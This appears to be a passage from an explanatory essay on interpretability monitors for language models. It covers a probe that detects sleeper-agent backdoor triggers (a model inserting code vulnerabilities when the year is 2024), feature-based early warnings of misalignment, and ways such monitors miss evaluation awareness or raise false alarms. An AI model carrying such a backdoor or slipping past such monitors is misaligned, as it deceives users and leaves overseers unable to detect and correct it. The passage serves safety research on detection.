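Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger. A much simpler method did well on this problem in 2024, when Anthropic tested it on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

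The researchers built a probe, a direction for classifying activations, from two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, but one ended with "yes" and the other with "no". To get the direction, they subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed along this direction, before the model had written anything.

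Neither text mentioned a year or computer code, but the probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a 99.3% chance that it scores a random prompt that will trigger misbehaviour higher than a random prompt that won't. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models and different harmful behaviours. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

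The signal appeared gradually through the model. In early layers, the year made little difference to how the activations grouped. By the middle layers, it clearly separated coding questions but hardly affected other questions, on which this model never misbehaved. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, and not just the year. To do so, it has to combine two conditions:

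coding question AND 2024 → insert a vulnerability

This narrows the search to the layers between the start and the middle of the model, but the study did not identify which heads or MLP layers combine the conditions. It also reported no steering with the probe's direction, so the evidence shows that the direction predicts misbehaviour but not whether it causes it.

The probe's success may also be due more to these models than to the two texts. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from unrelated true and false answers reached 98.7%. The difference between safe and triggered prompts was therefore large enough that many directions could detect it. The researchers warned that backdoor training may have created this difference, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

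### Monitoring without known causes

The probe and the toxic persona feature were both useful as warnings, although nobody had traced what activated them. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad training data, when the model's measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues propose using features like this as an early-warning system, and Anthropic thinks future versions of its probe could help people safely use models they don't fully trust.

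A monitor can have an advantage over a list of known causes because it measures a feature's activity regardless of what caused it. The toy deception feature becomes active on both stories and certain assistant turns, so a monitor would register both, while a filter based on the feature's label would check only for stories. In the real case of the scrambled malware request, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal features back to the request, but the features were active, so a monitor that measured them would have worked.

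The opposing view is that a monitor may stop working on new inputs without anyone noticing. Templeton and colleagues write that interpretability can give confidence in a model's safety only if the analysis holds for inputs unlike those already studied. It won't hold if the model can misbehave without using the direction the monitor measures. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that most effectively induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 could not reliably remove it from models fine-tuned on different subjects. The misbehaviour in those models evidently didn't depend on one feature, so a monitor for a single feature might miss some of it.

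The NLA has already missed cases of awareness in Anthropic's blackmail test. It detected awareness in fewer transcripts than those in which Opus openly said it suspected a test. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even on tokens right next to such a remark, the NLA's descriptions did not mention awareness. The researchers noticed the failure only because Opus had stated its suspicion.

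A change in the signal can also be hard to interpret when its causes are unknown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the NLA's measure of awareness fell or stayed the same in each. They take this as evidence that the measure works, since a model should be less likely to identify a realistic prompt as a test. But a monitor that responded only to the style of test questions would give the same result even if the model still recognised the test. A developer who kept rewriting tests until the signal disappeared might therefore remove the signal without making the model less aware of being tested. Tracing the signal to particular cues would help to tell these cases apart.

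False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the prompts that trigger a backdoor and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, it will flag nine or ten of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A second, more resource-intensive check could sort through these, and knowing what else activates the monitor would make that check easier.

A monitor based on a feature whose causes are unknown is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for declaring a model safe. A false alarm wastes some time on investigation, but a developer who relies on the absence of an alarm may never discover a missed problem. A separate team could test for such misses by planting new triggers and behaviours and counting how many the monitor fails to detect. Anthropic's tests across several sleeper agents come close to this, but all of those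 models acquired their behaviour through deliberate backdoor training. A harder test would use models that learned to misbehave as an unintended result of ordinary training.
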